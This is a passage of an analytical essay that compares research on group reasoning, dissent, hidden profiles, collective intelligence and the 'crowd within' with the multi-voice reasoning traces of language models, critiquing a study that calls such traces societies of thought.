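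In the third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 adopted that solution, although in four of them the most confident member had a wrong answer. In five groups one person won over all the others, who had agreed on a different answer. (The researchers left out a twelfth group, which understood the logic but argued that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.) Afterwards 39% of the students solved two new puzzles of the same kind by themselves, which shows that many had learned the reasoning as well as the answer.

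Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems where arguments should matter most, so their experiments show that people can judge an argument on its merits, but not that they usually do.

### When two observers are better than one

Two people who disagree about which faint patch on a screen was brighter can't prove their answers to each other, so they can usefully share only how sure they are. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how much sharing confidence helps in *Optimally interacting minds*. Pairs of people saw two displays of six striped patches, each lasting 85 milliseconds. One display included a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained it, and if their choices differed, the two talked until they agreed.

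The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how steeply correct choices increased with the difference in contrast. Suppose the true difference is c and person i perceives xᵢ, which is c plus random noise with standard deviation σᵢ. Less noise means greater sensitivity, so s is proportional to 1/σ. If each person conveys confidence as the perceived difference divided by their own noise, the pair can add the two reports and choose according to the sign of the total:

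x₁/σ₁ + x₂/σ₂

The signal in this total is c(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂). Each report has noise with standard deviation 1, and two independent noises of that size add up to √2. Dividing the signal by the noise gives the sensitivity of the pair:

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

With sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, the pair scores 1.8/√2 ≈ 1.27, which is better than either member. With 1 and 0.3, it scores 1.3/√2 ≈ 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone. The pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker observer is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, as sensitive as the stronger. Below that threshold, the weaker partner's confident mistakes reduce the pair's accuracy more than their correct answers improve it. The pair cannot correct for this because each person's stated confidence mixes what they saw with how reliable they are.

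If the two could share the perceived difference and its reliability separately, the formula would be √(s₁² + s₂²), and the same two pairs would score 1.28 and 1.04. This formula describes how one brain combines signals from different senses, and it never gives a result below the better signal.

The first formula fitted the data better. Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities did better together than their better members did alone. In another experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one person's display. The pairs then showed no reliable benefit from working together, and most of those below the 40% mark did worse than the better observer. Pairs could benefit without being told the correct answer after each trial, but the benefit disappeared when they could see each other's choices and not discuss them.

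The derivation assumes that the two people's errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the noise in the total is √(2 + 2ρ) instead of √2. Two observers who each have a sensitivity of 1 would have a joint sensitivity of √(2/(1 + ρ)). This is 1.41 when ρ is 0, 1.15 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when ρ is 1, so two people who always make the same errors gain nothing by combining their judgments.

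### Sincere and assigned dissent

Kim and colleagues write that differences among people help problem solving "particularly when accompanied by authentic dissent", by which they mean disagreement from someone who believes what they are saying. Organisations often use a devil's advocate instead, a member assigned to argue against the group's preferred option.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and others that compared these kinds of dissent. In the first, participants separated by partitions used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. All of them favoured a low award. They didn't know that the researchers had scripted every message they received, including those from a dissenter who wanted a high award. Some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, and others that the experimenter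 had assigned the role. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases, but sincere dissent led people to consider both sides, whereas the devil's advocate led them to think of more reasons for their own position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate could match a sincere dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter, and then listed as many solutions as they could. There were three kinds of advocate: one whose own view the group did not know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The last kind differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been assigned the role. Groups with a sincere dissenter still produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of advocate, and the results hardly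 differed among the three kinds.

Spirituality & Health gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the finding has exceptions. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, for example, reports that assigning a devil's advocate improved decisions in teams whose members each held a different piece of the evidence. Perhaps an assigned critic helps more when people need to share facts than when they need to reconsider an opinion.

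A model's objections to its own reasoning fit neither category neatly. Nobody told DeepSeek-R1 to object when it wrote that its starting compound was "not benzene", but no voice in the trace had held the opposing view beforehand, and none was bound to keep defending it. Other objections in this research are much closer to the devil's advocate. Budget forcing inserts "Wait" whether or not anything is wrong, and when Kim and colleagues had a model write their training dialogues, they told it that disagreement could be helpful. People often carry on as before when they don't take a critic seriously, and the model did much the same in the failed Countdown trace, where it kept trying the same kind of sum after the second voice called for a new approach.

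Sincerity may not matter in the same way for a model. People may discount a devil's advocate because they know the advocate is acting and won't be persuaded by any reply. Nothing in a reasoning trace obviously corresponds to that knowledge. For models, it may be more useful to ask whether an objection responds to an actual error. To test this, researchers could compare objections that a model wrote unprompted with objections inserted at random points, and count how often each kind leads the model to repair a wrong step or abandon a right one.

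### When discussion makes matters worse

Discussion can also fail when every member is sincere and willing to share. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member read only a misleading part of it, though the group together had all of it. In one version, each member read two of A's eight good points and all four bad ones, but all of B's four good points and only one bad one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because members can see which option is best only by combining what they know.

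When everyone had all the information, 83% of the groups chose A, compared with only 18% when the information was divided. Discussion did not correct the problem. In the version favouring B, support for B rose from 61% of the students before discussion to 75% afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%.

Simple probability explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, while a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.30. People also tend to mention facts that favour the candidate they already prefer. Warning the students that others might have different information was not enough to overcome this. Money apparently isn't enough either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes found that groups still missed hidden profiles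 when they stood to earn more by finding them, and pointed to limited memory as an explanation.

In another version, Stasser and Titus split the initial support between B and C, expecting the conflict to draw out more information about A. Only 12% of these groups chose A. Since conflict between two wrong answers rarely led groups to the right one, the number of conflicts in a reasoning trace should not be treated as a measure of its quality.

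When people who already agree discuss a question, the group becomes more extreme, because each person adds new reasons for the shared view and nobody challenges those reasons. Sunstein (2007) opens a discussion of this effect, called group polarisation, with an experiment on about sixty people in Colorado. Mercier and Sperber object to treating polarisation as a general law of discussion. They think it arises when an institution or an experimenter makes people debate something they already agree on, and that groups that start out divided often move closer together.

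Groups may also follow the wrong person. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. Pairs adopted the more confident member's answer in all 24 cases where that member was right, but also in seven of the 12 where that member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson later found that one cause is that the only member with the right answer may not mention it if unsure. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises Koriat's studies of pairs, which found that people go on relying on confidence even when it is misleading, so that pairs do worse than individuals. Moshman, whose card experiment is the standard example of a group success, also accepts that groups can be less rational than their members.

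### How much of this one trace can reproduce

Argument helps people reason in large part because they know different things, form their own judgements and have something to gain or lose. A single reasoning trace barely meets any of these conditions.

One network generates all the voices, so no voice has information that the others lack. The failure that Stasser and Titus studied therefore cannot occur in its original form, but the voices also cannot benefit from pooling private information. The nearest equivalent is information the network could recall but has not yet written down. In the chemistry trace, for example, one voice brings up similar reactions that had not been mentioned. This can be valuable, but it is more like one person remembering something than a colleague supplying it.

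The voices do not judge independently either. Trouche's students and Bahrami's observers committed to an answer before hearing anyone else's, but in a trace, every voice after the first continues from what the earlier ones wrote, including their mistakes. ρ in the pair formula is therefore likely to be high, though the study's diversity scores do not show whether it is, because they do not measure whether the voices make different errors. A single network has one advantage over a pair of people in that its later steps can draw on its internal activity from earlier steps as well as on the words. This is closer to the case described by the formula for signals within one brain, where combining never hurts, but that formula also needs two different signals.

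The Countdown experiment gave one reward for the whole attempt, so no voice could gain by winning the argument or lose by being misled. Mercier and Sperber attribute both speakers' bias and listeners' vigilance to such gains and losses. Without these stakes, the model can drop an idea, good or bad, with no loss of face. The Swiss students who alone had the right answer had to defend it against a unanimous group, but nothing requires a voice in a trace to hold out like that.

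A trace can reproduce the "truth wins" pattern, at least on problems such as Countdown, where answers are easier to check than to find. This fits the study's estimates, in which conflict had no positive association with accuracy, because recognising a right answer does not require anyone to have argued for a wrong one. But it makes the parallel with groups fairly weak, since a person working alone who tries many combinations and checks each one benefits in the same way.

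The argumentative theory holds that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, which is a large part of why they need one another. Checking whether a model does the same would test the parallel better than counting objections. Researchers could take wrong steps from a model's own traces and show it each one twice, once as its own earlier reasoning and once as someone else's argument, keeping the wording and surrounding text the same. If the model found more errors when the argument was presented as someone else's, it would share the human weakness, and writing all the voices itself would be a poor substitute for arguing with someone else. If it found as many errors either way, it would lack the bias that makes discussion so valuable to people, and its gains from conversational reasoning would need a different explanation.

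## When diversity makes a group more intelligent

Kim and colleagues' comparison of reasoning traces with human groups relies on diversity as much as on argument. They suggest that voices with different personalities and expertise challenge one another, which keeps a model from accepting a misleading first idea. The human research they cite covers a general ability that some groups have, the gain from combining different methods or estimates, and the mix of personalities in work teams. These are separate things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, people with very different personalities may all make the same arithmetic mistake, and a group may be good at many kinds of task simply because its members are clever.

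### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called c, for collective intelligence.

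In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, reaching moral judgments, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. Each member also took an intelligence test, and each group ended by playing draughts (checkers) against a computer. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between groups as possible. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the next for 18%.

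The 43% needs a baseline. If five sets of scores were unrelated, each factor would account for 20%. If every pair of tasks had the same correlation r, the first factor's share would be

(1 + 4r) / 5.

The average correlation in the study was 0.28, which gives 42%, so the headline figure mostly restates a modest average correlation. Correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.12 (brainstorming and moral judgment) to 0.50 (the visual puzzles and typing). Tests of individual intelligence give similar shares, typically 30–50%.

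The c score predicted a group's success at draughts with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the intelligence of the cleverest member. The last two correlations were not statistically significant, but with only 40 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real contribution from individual intelligence.

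In the second study, which used 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44% of the variance. The groups finished with an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did this task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict performance, but c did.

Woolley and colleagues also looked for the causes of c. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it, but average social sensitivity did, with a correlation of 0.26. In the groups that wore recording badges, c was lower when speaking turns were more unequal (a correlation of −0.41). Groups with more women scored higher, largely because the women did better on the test of social sensitivity. None of these factors measures how much the members' views, knowledge or methods differed, so the finding supports a link between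 a group's ability and how its members treat one another but does not test the value of diversity.

The test of social sensitivity shows people 36 photographs of eyes and asks them to choose among four descriptions of each person's mental state. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) compared 32 groups that worked around a table with 36 groups that used only text chat, all with four members. The first factor explained 49% of the variance face to face and 41% online. Average scores on the eyes test correlated with c at 0.53 face to face and 0.55 online. This makes the comparison with a reasoning trace, which is also text, a little less far-fetched.

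### Disputes over the factor

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither equal turn-taking nor having more women helped. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks.

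A general factor can also appear for mundane reasons. For example, if a few groups are bored and do badly on every task, scores across the tasks will correlate even if the other groups show no common pattern.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled the available evidence. Across eight samples with 857 groups, c correlated with performance on separate tasks at 0.26, half the figure from the draughts game. In the five samples that also measured members' intelligence, the average correlation between that intelligence and group performance was only 0.06. This result favours Woolley's side, although three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put the same correlation at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues judged about 80% of the studies too small to detect such correlations reliably.

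They also found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. But the independent studies gave groups three to five tasks and the others gave them five to eleven, and a general factor is harder to find with fewer tasks.

Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied the same year with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. How a group worked together predicted c best, followed by members' individual skill and then group composition. Later work has not settled the causes. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women, though more conscientious groups did somewhat better.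 According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, the eyes test often has a ceiling effect, meaning many people score near the top and the test distinguishes poorly between them.

Groups probably differ in a fairly general ability, at least on sets of short tasks like these. It is much less certain how much of that difference comes from something other than the members' individual abilities.

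### What a test on models would need

To look for c in models, a researcher would need many groups, a wide range of tasks, and a separate measure of each member's ability. Groups that did well on one task would have to do well on others, and the common factor would have to predict a group's performance on a new task better than its members' individual scores did.

Kim and colleagues did not measure a collective intelligence factor (c). They used many problems but only six models, and a factor found across six models would mainly show that some models are better than others. Such a factor would be closer to g, the general intelligence factor for individuals, than to c, because each model is compared as an individual.

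Measuring the members is harder still. Woolley's team could test each person's intelligence outside the group, but researchers cannot test the sceptical checker in the chemistry trace separately, because it exists only in that trace. They could prompt the model to solve problems while acting as a checker, but this would measure how well the whole network performs in that role. It is unclear what it would mean for a society of thought to be more able than its members when every member is the same network.

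Turn-taking is easier to study. The judge model already divides each trace among its voices, so researchers could calculate how evenly the voices share the text and compare traces of the same problem that differ in evenness. The study's Jaccard index does not measure this. Evenness may matter less in a trace than among people, because a committee may miss something that only its silent member knows, while a voice that checks the reasoning may need to appear only once.

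### Errors that cancel

Diversity has a more exact meaning when people estimate a number. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The guesses differ from their own average by 5, 1 and 4, and the mean of the squares of those differences is 14. The three figures fit together:

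1 = 15 − 14.

This is an identity, true for any set of guesses:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Here the crowd error is the squared error of the average guess, and diversity is the variance of the guesses around that average. Scott Page, an economist whose work on diversity the study cites, calls this result the diversity prediction theorem. It implies that the crowd error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses, and that it is smaller whenever people disagree.

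Increasing diversity can also increase the crowd error, because changing a guess can change both terms on the right of the formula. If the third person guesses 21 instead of 15, diversity rises from 14 to 38, but the average individual error rises from 15 to 47, so the crowd error rises from 1 to 9. Disagreement helps only when it doesn't reduce individual accuracy too much, or when the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth.

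The diversity term in the identity measures the spread of the answers, in the same units as the error, not differences in personality. The study instead measures expertise diversity as the distance between short descriptions such as "theoretical physicist" and "software engineer". Two voices with those descriptions may give the same wrong answer, in which case the identity's diversity term is zero.

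### When people share their errors

A second formula shows how quickly shared mistakes use up the benefit of numbers. Suppose each of N people makes an error with variance σ², with no tendency to guess too high or too low, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

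σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With five people and independent errors, this variance is 0.2σ², a fifth of a single person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.68σ², so the five are about as accurate as 1.5 independent people (1/0.68 ≈ 1.47). Adding more people with the same correlation hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below 0.6σ², whereas two independent people would bring it down to 0.5σ².

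The two formulas agree because high correlation is equivalent to low diversity of answers. With five people and a correlation of 0.6, the expected diversity is 0.32σ². Subtracting that from an average individual error of σ² leaves 0.68σ².

### Methods that complement each other

Most of the study's problems require a solution rather than an estimate, so averaging helps little. A model cannot solve a Countdown puzzle by averaging two wrong equations. Lu Hong and Scott Page's theory is more relevant. Their 2004 paper, *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, models a group as a relay of searchers.

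Hong and Page's simulation places 2,000 points around a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher has three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11, drawn from the numbers 1 to 12. It looks ahead by each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps reaches one. In a group, the next searcher continues from there, and the search ends when nobody can improve on the current point. Hong and Page ranked all the searchers by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten chosen at random. The best ten reached an average of about 92.6 and the random ten about 94.5.

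The best searchers tend to have similar step sizes, so they get stuck in the same places. Ten random searchers together have a wider variety. Each lacks a given step size with probability 0.75, so all ten lack it with probability 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06, and on average the group has about eleven of the twelve sizes.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and a smaller example than theirs shows how it works. The example has four points, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two kinds of searcher, A and B.

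| Start | A stops at | B stops at | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | 4 |

A is better than B, but ten copies of A still average 3.25. A group of ten drawn at random from an equal mixture of A and B will almost certainly contain both and reach 4 from any starting point.

The general theorem needs much the same conditions. It assumes that no searcher finds the best point from every start, that at every point except the best, at least one kind of searcher can find a better one, and that one kind is better on average than all the rest. Then, if the pool is large enough, its best members are all copies of that one kind, and a large enough random group beats them.

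Abigail Thompson (2014), a mathematician, attacked this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, which she presented as an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. She pointed out that the theorem needs a further condition, because without one, two searchers could move the group back and forth forever between two equally good points. Even with that gap repaired, she argued, the theorem is trivial because it compares a group assumed to contain everything needed to solve the problem with a group of clones assumed to be unable to solve it. She thought the random group succeeded in the simulation because randomness often helps a search, not because the group was diverse.

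Daniel Singer (2019) replied to the point about randomness in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, arguing that a group does well because of the different steps its members have between them, and that drawing members at random is only one way to get those steps. The calculation above supports him, since deliberately choosing searchers to cover all twelve steps would give the same benefit. The charge of triviality is harder to answer. A defender can say that the simulation shows the effect without clones, and that a theorem may be useful even if its proof is easy. But the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a real committee, or a real trace, meets its conditions.

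The simulation's result also depends heavily on its landscape. When the values are random, doing well on one circle doesn't make a searcher more likely to do well on another, so no searcher has expertise. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) tested less random landscapes and found that groups of the best performers could beat diverse groups when problems had more structure, because some methods were then better than others. Problems in mathematics and chemistry surely have a great deal of structure.

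### Personality in human teams

Kim and colleagues' most specific comparison with human groups is about personality. They write that variety in extraversion and neuroticism improves a human team's performance while variety in conscientiousness harms it, and that the voices in reasoning models' traces fit this pattern. As support, they cite a 2015 review of cognitive diversity in teams and a study of factory workers.

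*Relating Member Ability and Personality to Work-Team Processes and Team Effectiveness* (Barrick, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) studied 652 factory workers in 51 teams. Supervisors gave higher ratings to teams with more mental ability, conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). These findings are mainly about a team's overall level of each trait. On how traits vary within a team, a later review credits Barrick and colleagues with finding that teams did better when their members were similarly conscientious.

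The claim about extraversion and neuroticism fits a different study, which *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* does not cite. In *The relationship between work-team personality composition and the job performance of teams*, Neuman, Wagner and Christiansen (1999) assessed 328 retail assistants in 82 teams and found that teams whose members varied more in extraversion and in emotional stability performed better. But Mohammed and Angell (2003) found the opposite for neuroticism in *Personality heterogeneity in teams*, which followed 59 teams of business students. Variety in neuroticism and agreeableness lowered the teams' marks for oral presentations, while variety in extraversion raised them.

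When single studies disagree, a meta-analysis is a better guide. In *Personality and Team Performance*, Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues (2006) combined results on the spread of personality traits within teams. They used six samples with 332 teams for each trait except openness, which had four samples with 222 teams. The right-hand column below gives their correlations between each trait's spread and team performance. The other columns give how much wider the spread is in the reasoning models' traces than in those of their instruction-tuned counterparts. The units differ, so only the signs are comparable.

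| Trait | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 | −0.12 |
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 | −0.24 |

Conscientiousness is the only trait for which the models match the findings on human teams. Variety in agreeableness shows the second largest increase in the models, but it is associated with slightly worse performance in human teams. Variety in the other three traits has no reliable effect on human teams' performance. Neuroticism, whose variety increases most in the models, has one of the smallest effects.

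The result for neuroticism does vary with the kind of team. The correlation was 0.16 in professional teams, just short of significance, and −0.11 in student teams. The student teams worked for between an hour and about thirteen weeks on creative or problem-solving tasks, which are closer to the study's reasoning problems than professional work such as laying cables or serving customers. The student result is therefore more relevant, and it is evidence against the claimed match.

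Mixing levels of extraversion has a plausible theory behind it, but with a correlation of 0.06, it has thin support as an engineering principle. Talkative, assertive people may fight over who leads, so a team that mixes them with quieter people could work better. *The Team Personality–Team Performance Relationship Revisited* (2009) describes this "complementary fit" as what trait theories predict for extraversion, while the same theories recommend high levels of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. *When & How Diversity Benefits Teams* (2009) notes that demographic, cognitive and personality diversity seem to have no consistent general effects on what teams achieve, and that researchers have therefore turned to the conditions under which diversity helps or harms.

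Even the match on conscientiousness may reflect high average scores rather than low diversity. Kim and colleagues remark that most of DeepSeek-R1's voices were surprisingly hard-working. If every voice scores close to 5 on a five-point scale, the scores cannot vary much. Human teams with a higher average for conscientiousness also tend to vary less in it. A team without a slacker has both a higher average and a smaller spread, and either could explain why it does well.

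Psychologists use the Big Five to measure traits they expect to stay much the same across situations and years, but a voice lasts for only part of one trace, and the judge scores it on what it does there. Nobody has shown that a model's "sceptic" on one problem has the same profile as its sceptic on the next. The study's mediation analysis also leaves out personality and expertise diversity, so it cannot show whether more diverse traces are more often right, even within a single model.

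### Whether one network can supply the differences

For estimates, the independence of errors matters most, but even separate language models often make the same errors. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

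Models' answers to open-ended tasks also lack variety. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver.

Repeated runs of one model also share errors, because the same problems are hard for it each time. If p is the model's chance of solving a given problem and p̄ is its average over all problems, the correlation between the results of two separate runs is

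ρ = variance of p / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability p = 0.9 and the other half with p = 0.3. Its average accuracy is 0.6, the variance of p is 0.09, and ρ = 0.09/0.24 ≈ 0.38. If five runs take a majority vote and all wrong runs give the same wrong answer, accuracy is 0.99 on the easy half and 0.16 on the hard half, or 0.58 overall, slightly worse than a single run. If p were 0.6 on every problem, the same vote would raise accuracy to 0.68. A single run has the same average accuracy in both cases, but in the first case the runs tend to fail on the same problems.

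The voices in a trace share their weights, as repeated runs do, and can also inherit one another's mistakes. But later voices can use the earlier text to avoid what has already failed, whereas separate runs may all try the same bad sum. The errors in a trace's later attempts may therefore even be *negatively* correlated with those in its earlier ones. With five estimates, a correlation of −0.25 would reduce the variance of the average to zero, though real traces will not come close to that.

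Differences of method are easier for one network to supply. The text so far is part of the network's input, so the same weights can calculate after one sentence and check after another. Hong and Page's searchers need to get stuck in different places, but they do not need separate brains or independent errors. On Countdown, the network might try sums and differences in one stretch of text and work backwards from the factors of the target in another. Together, the two methods could solve puzzles that neither would solve alone. A single trace can therefore contain useful diversity of this kind, as can the work of one person who uses several methods.

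Whether a trace has the kind of diversity that makes a group more intelligent depends on the methods its voices use, and personality profiles are a poor guide to those methods. In the failed attempt to make 14, the judge gave the two voices clearly different profiles, rating one more open and much less conscientious than the other, yet the trace used only addition and subtraction.

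## How one person can gain from several viewpoints

A single network can supply different methods, but that does not show that one thinker gains by arguing with itself. Kim and colleagues need this claim to extend their argument from committees to reasoning traces. They support it by citing theorists who held that thinking is internalized conversation, and psychologists who found that people reason better when they step back from their own point of view. They do not cite the most direct tests, in which one person answers the same question twice and researchers check whether the two answers combined are more accurate than the first alone.

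### Thought as inner conversation

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky theorized that children first use speech to deal with other people, then talk aloud to themselves while they work, and by early school age do this silently. In his experiments, children's talk to themselves nearly doubled when they met an obstacle such as a missing pencil, which suggested to him that it helped them plan. On this account, children internalize a way of directing their own behaviour. A child who thinks "now the blue one" is using a tool learned from adults, though not necessarily imagining an adult.

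The American philosopher George Herbert Mead considered the imagined partner essential. In his account, people think by taking other people's attitude towards what they are about to do, and then responding to it. A baseball player, for example, has to anticipate what everyone else on the field will do. With experience, these attitudes combine into what Mead called the "generalized other", the viewpoint of the community as a whole. The inner conversation he describes is therefore between a person and a composite of everyone else, which is quite different from a panel of specialists.

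The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley's 1902 theory of the "looking-glass self" is mainly about self-image. People imagine how they appear to someone, imagine that person's judgment, and feel pride or shame. Elsewhere in the same book, Cooley described thinking as imagined conversation, but the looking-glass self does not cover problem solving.

Mikhail Bakhtin's reading of Dostoevsky's novels comes closest to the idea of a society of thought. Bakhtin found that the characters' inner speech is full of other people's words and that they answer objections nobody has yet made. Each voice keeps its own outlook, and Dostoevsky does not merge them into one view. Bakhtin's reading therefore fits poorly with reconciliation, the fourth of the study's conversational behaviours.

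Kim and colleagues name Bakhtin, Cooley and Mead, though their reference list contains nothing by Mead. They credit Bakhtin with the "dialogic self", but the psychologist Hubert Hermans and two colleagues developed that idea from his work in a 1992 article, which the study also cites. It is a pity that they leave out Vygotsky. His is the theory in which people learn speech from others and then use it as a tool for solving problems alone, much as a model learns from people's writing and is then rewarded for right answers.

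The four theories are about what thinking is and where it comes from. None of them implies that a thinker with more inner voices will be right more often.

The study also cites the social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed to explain why primates have such large brains for their body size. Species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, which Dunbar attributes to the mental demands of keeping track of many relationships. However, a 2017 comparison of more than 140 primate species found that diet predicted brain size better than group life did. Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains why large brains evolved and does not show that simulating a discussion improves anyone's answer to a problem, so it supports the study indirectly at best.

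### Two guesses from one head

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked some people for a second, different guess immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, and a delayed one improved it about a third as much.

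In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with Belgian students in a preregistered study. They also collected figures from two other attempts, one by Hourihan and Benjamin and an unpublished one by Banker and McCoy. The errors below are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

| Experiment | People | Error of first guess | Error of average | Reduction |
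|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin, immediate | 170 | 502 | 484 | 4% |
| Banker and McCoy, immediate | 201 | 463 | 452 | 2% (not significant) |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 467 | 10% |

Averaging one person's guesses has a real but small benefit. The extra benefit of waiting between guesses is less certain. In the replication, averaging reduced the first guess's error by 50 points when people guessed again after three weeks, and by 48 points when they guessed again immediately.

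Second guesses were also worse than first ones, so the gain came entirely from averaging the two. In the original immediate condition, second guesses had an error of 638, against 555 for first guesses, so people who replaced their first answer with their second would have been about 15% further off.

### Why a second guess adds so little

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses a much larger data set to show how quickly the benefit runs out. It analyses almost 1.2 million guesses from three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors estimated the number of objects in a giant champagne glass to win a share of €100,000, and many entered several times.

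Suppose that each guess has an error with three parts: a bias μ that everyone shares, a personal bias with variance τ², and noise with variance σ² that changes from one guess to the next. The expected squared errors are then

one person, t guesses: μ² + τ² + σ²/t

T people, one guess each: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

Repeating the question removes only the noise, while asking other people also averages out the personal biases. If one person could guess for ever, the first error would fall to μ² + τ², and the number of people needed to match it is

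T = 1 + σ²/τ².

In the casino data, personal bias had about twice the variance of the noise, so T is about 1.5. An unlimited number of guesses from one person is therefore worth about as much as guesses from one and a half people. The earlier formula for shared errors gives the same limit when the correlation is two-thirds. When the researchers kept the guesses in their original order, the estimates rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 because players also improved with practice.

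Delay seemed to help here. The correlation between a player's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when the player entered them together to about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. But players chose when to guess again, and they could talk to one another in the meantime.

### Assuming the first answer is wrong

If waiting helps by weakening the influence of the first guess, deliberately changing viewpoint might do the same immediately. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested this with 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Half then saw each first estimate again and were asked to assume it was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. The others estimated again without seeing their first answers.

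A second estimate does not have to be better than the first to be useful. If the first has an error of e, above the truth, and the second an error of d, their average is closer to the truth whenever

−3e < d < e.

If an event took place in 1700 and a person's first estimate is 1710, averaging it with a second estimate between 1670 and 1710 brings the result closer to the true date. The second estimate can be almost three times as far off as the first if it is wrong in the opposite direction.

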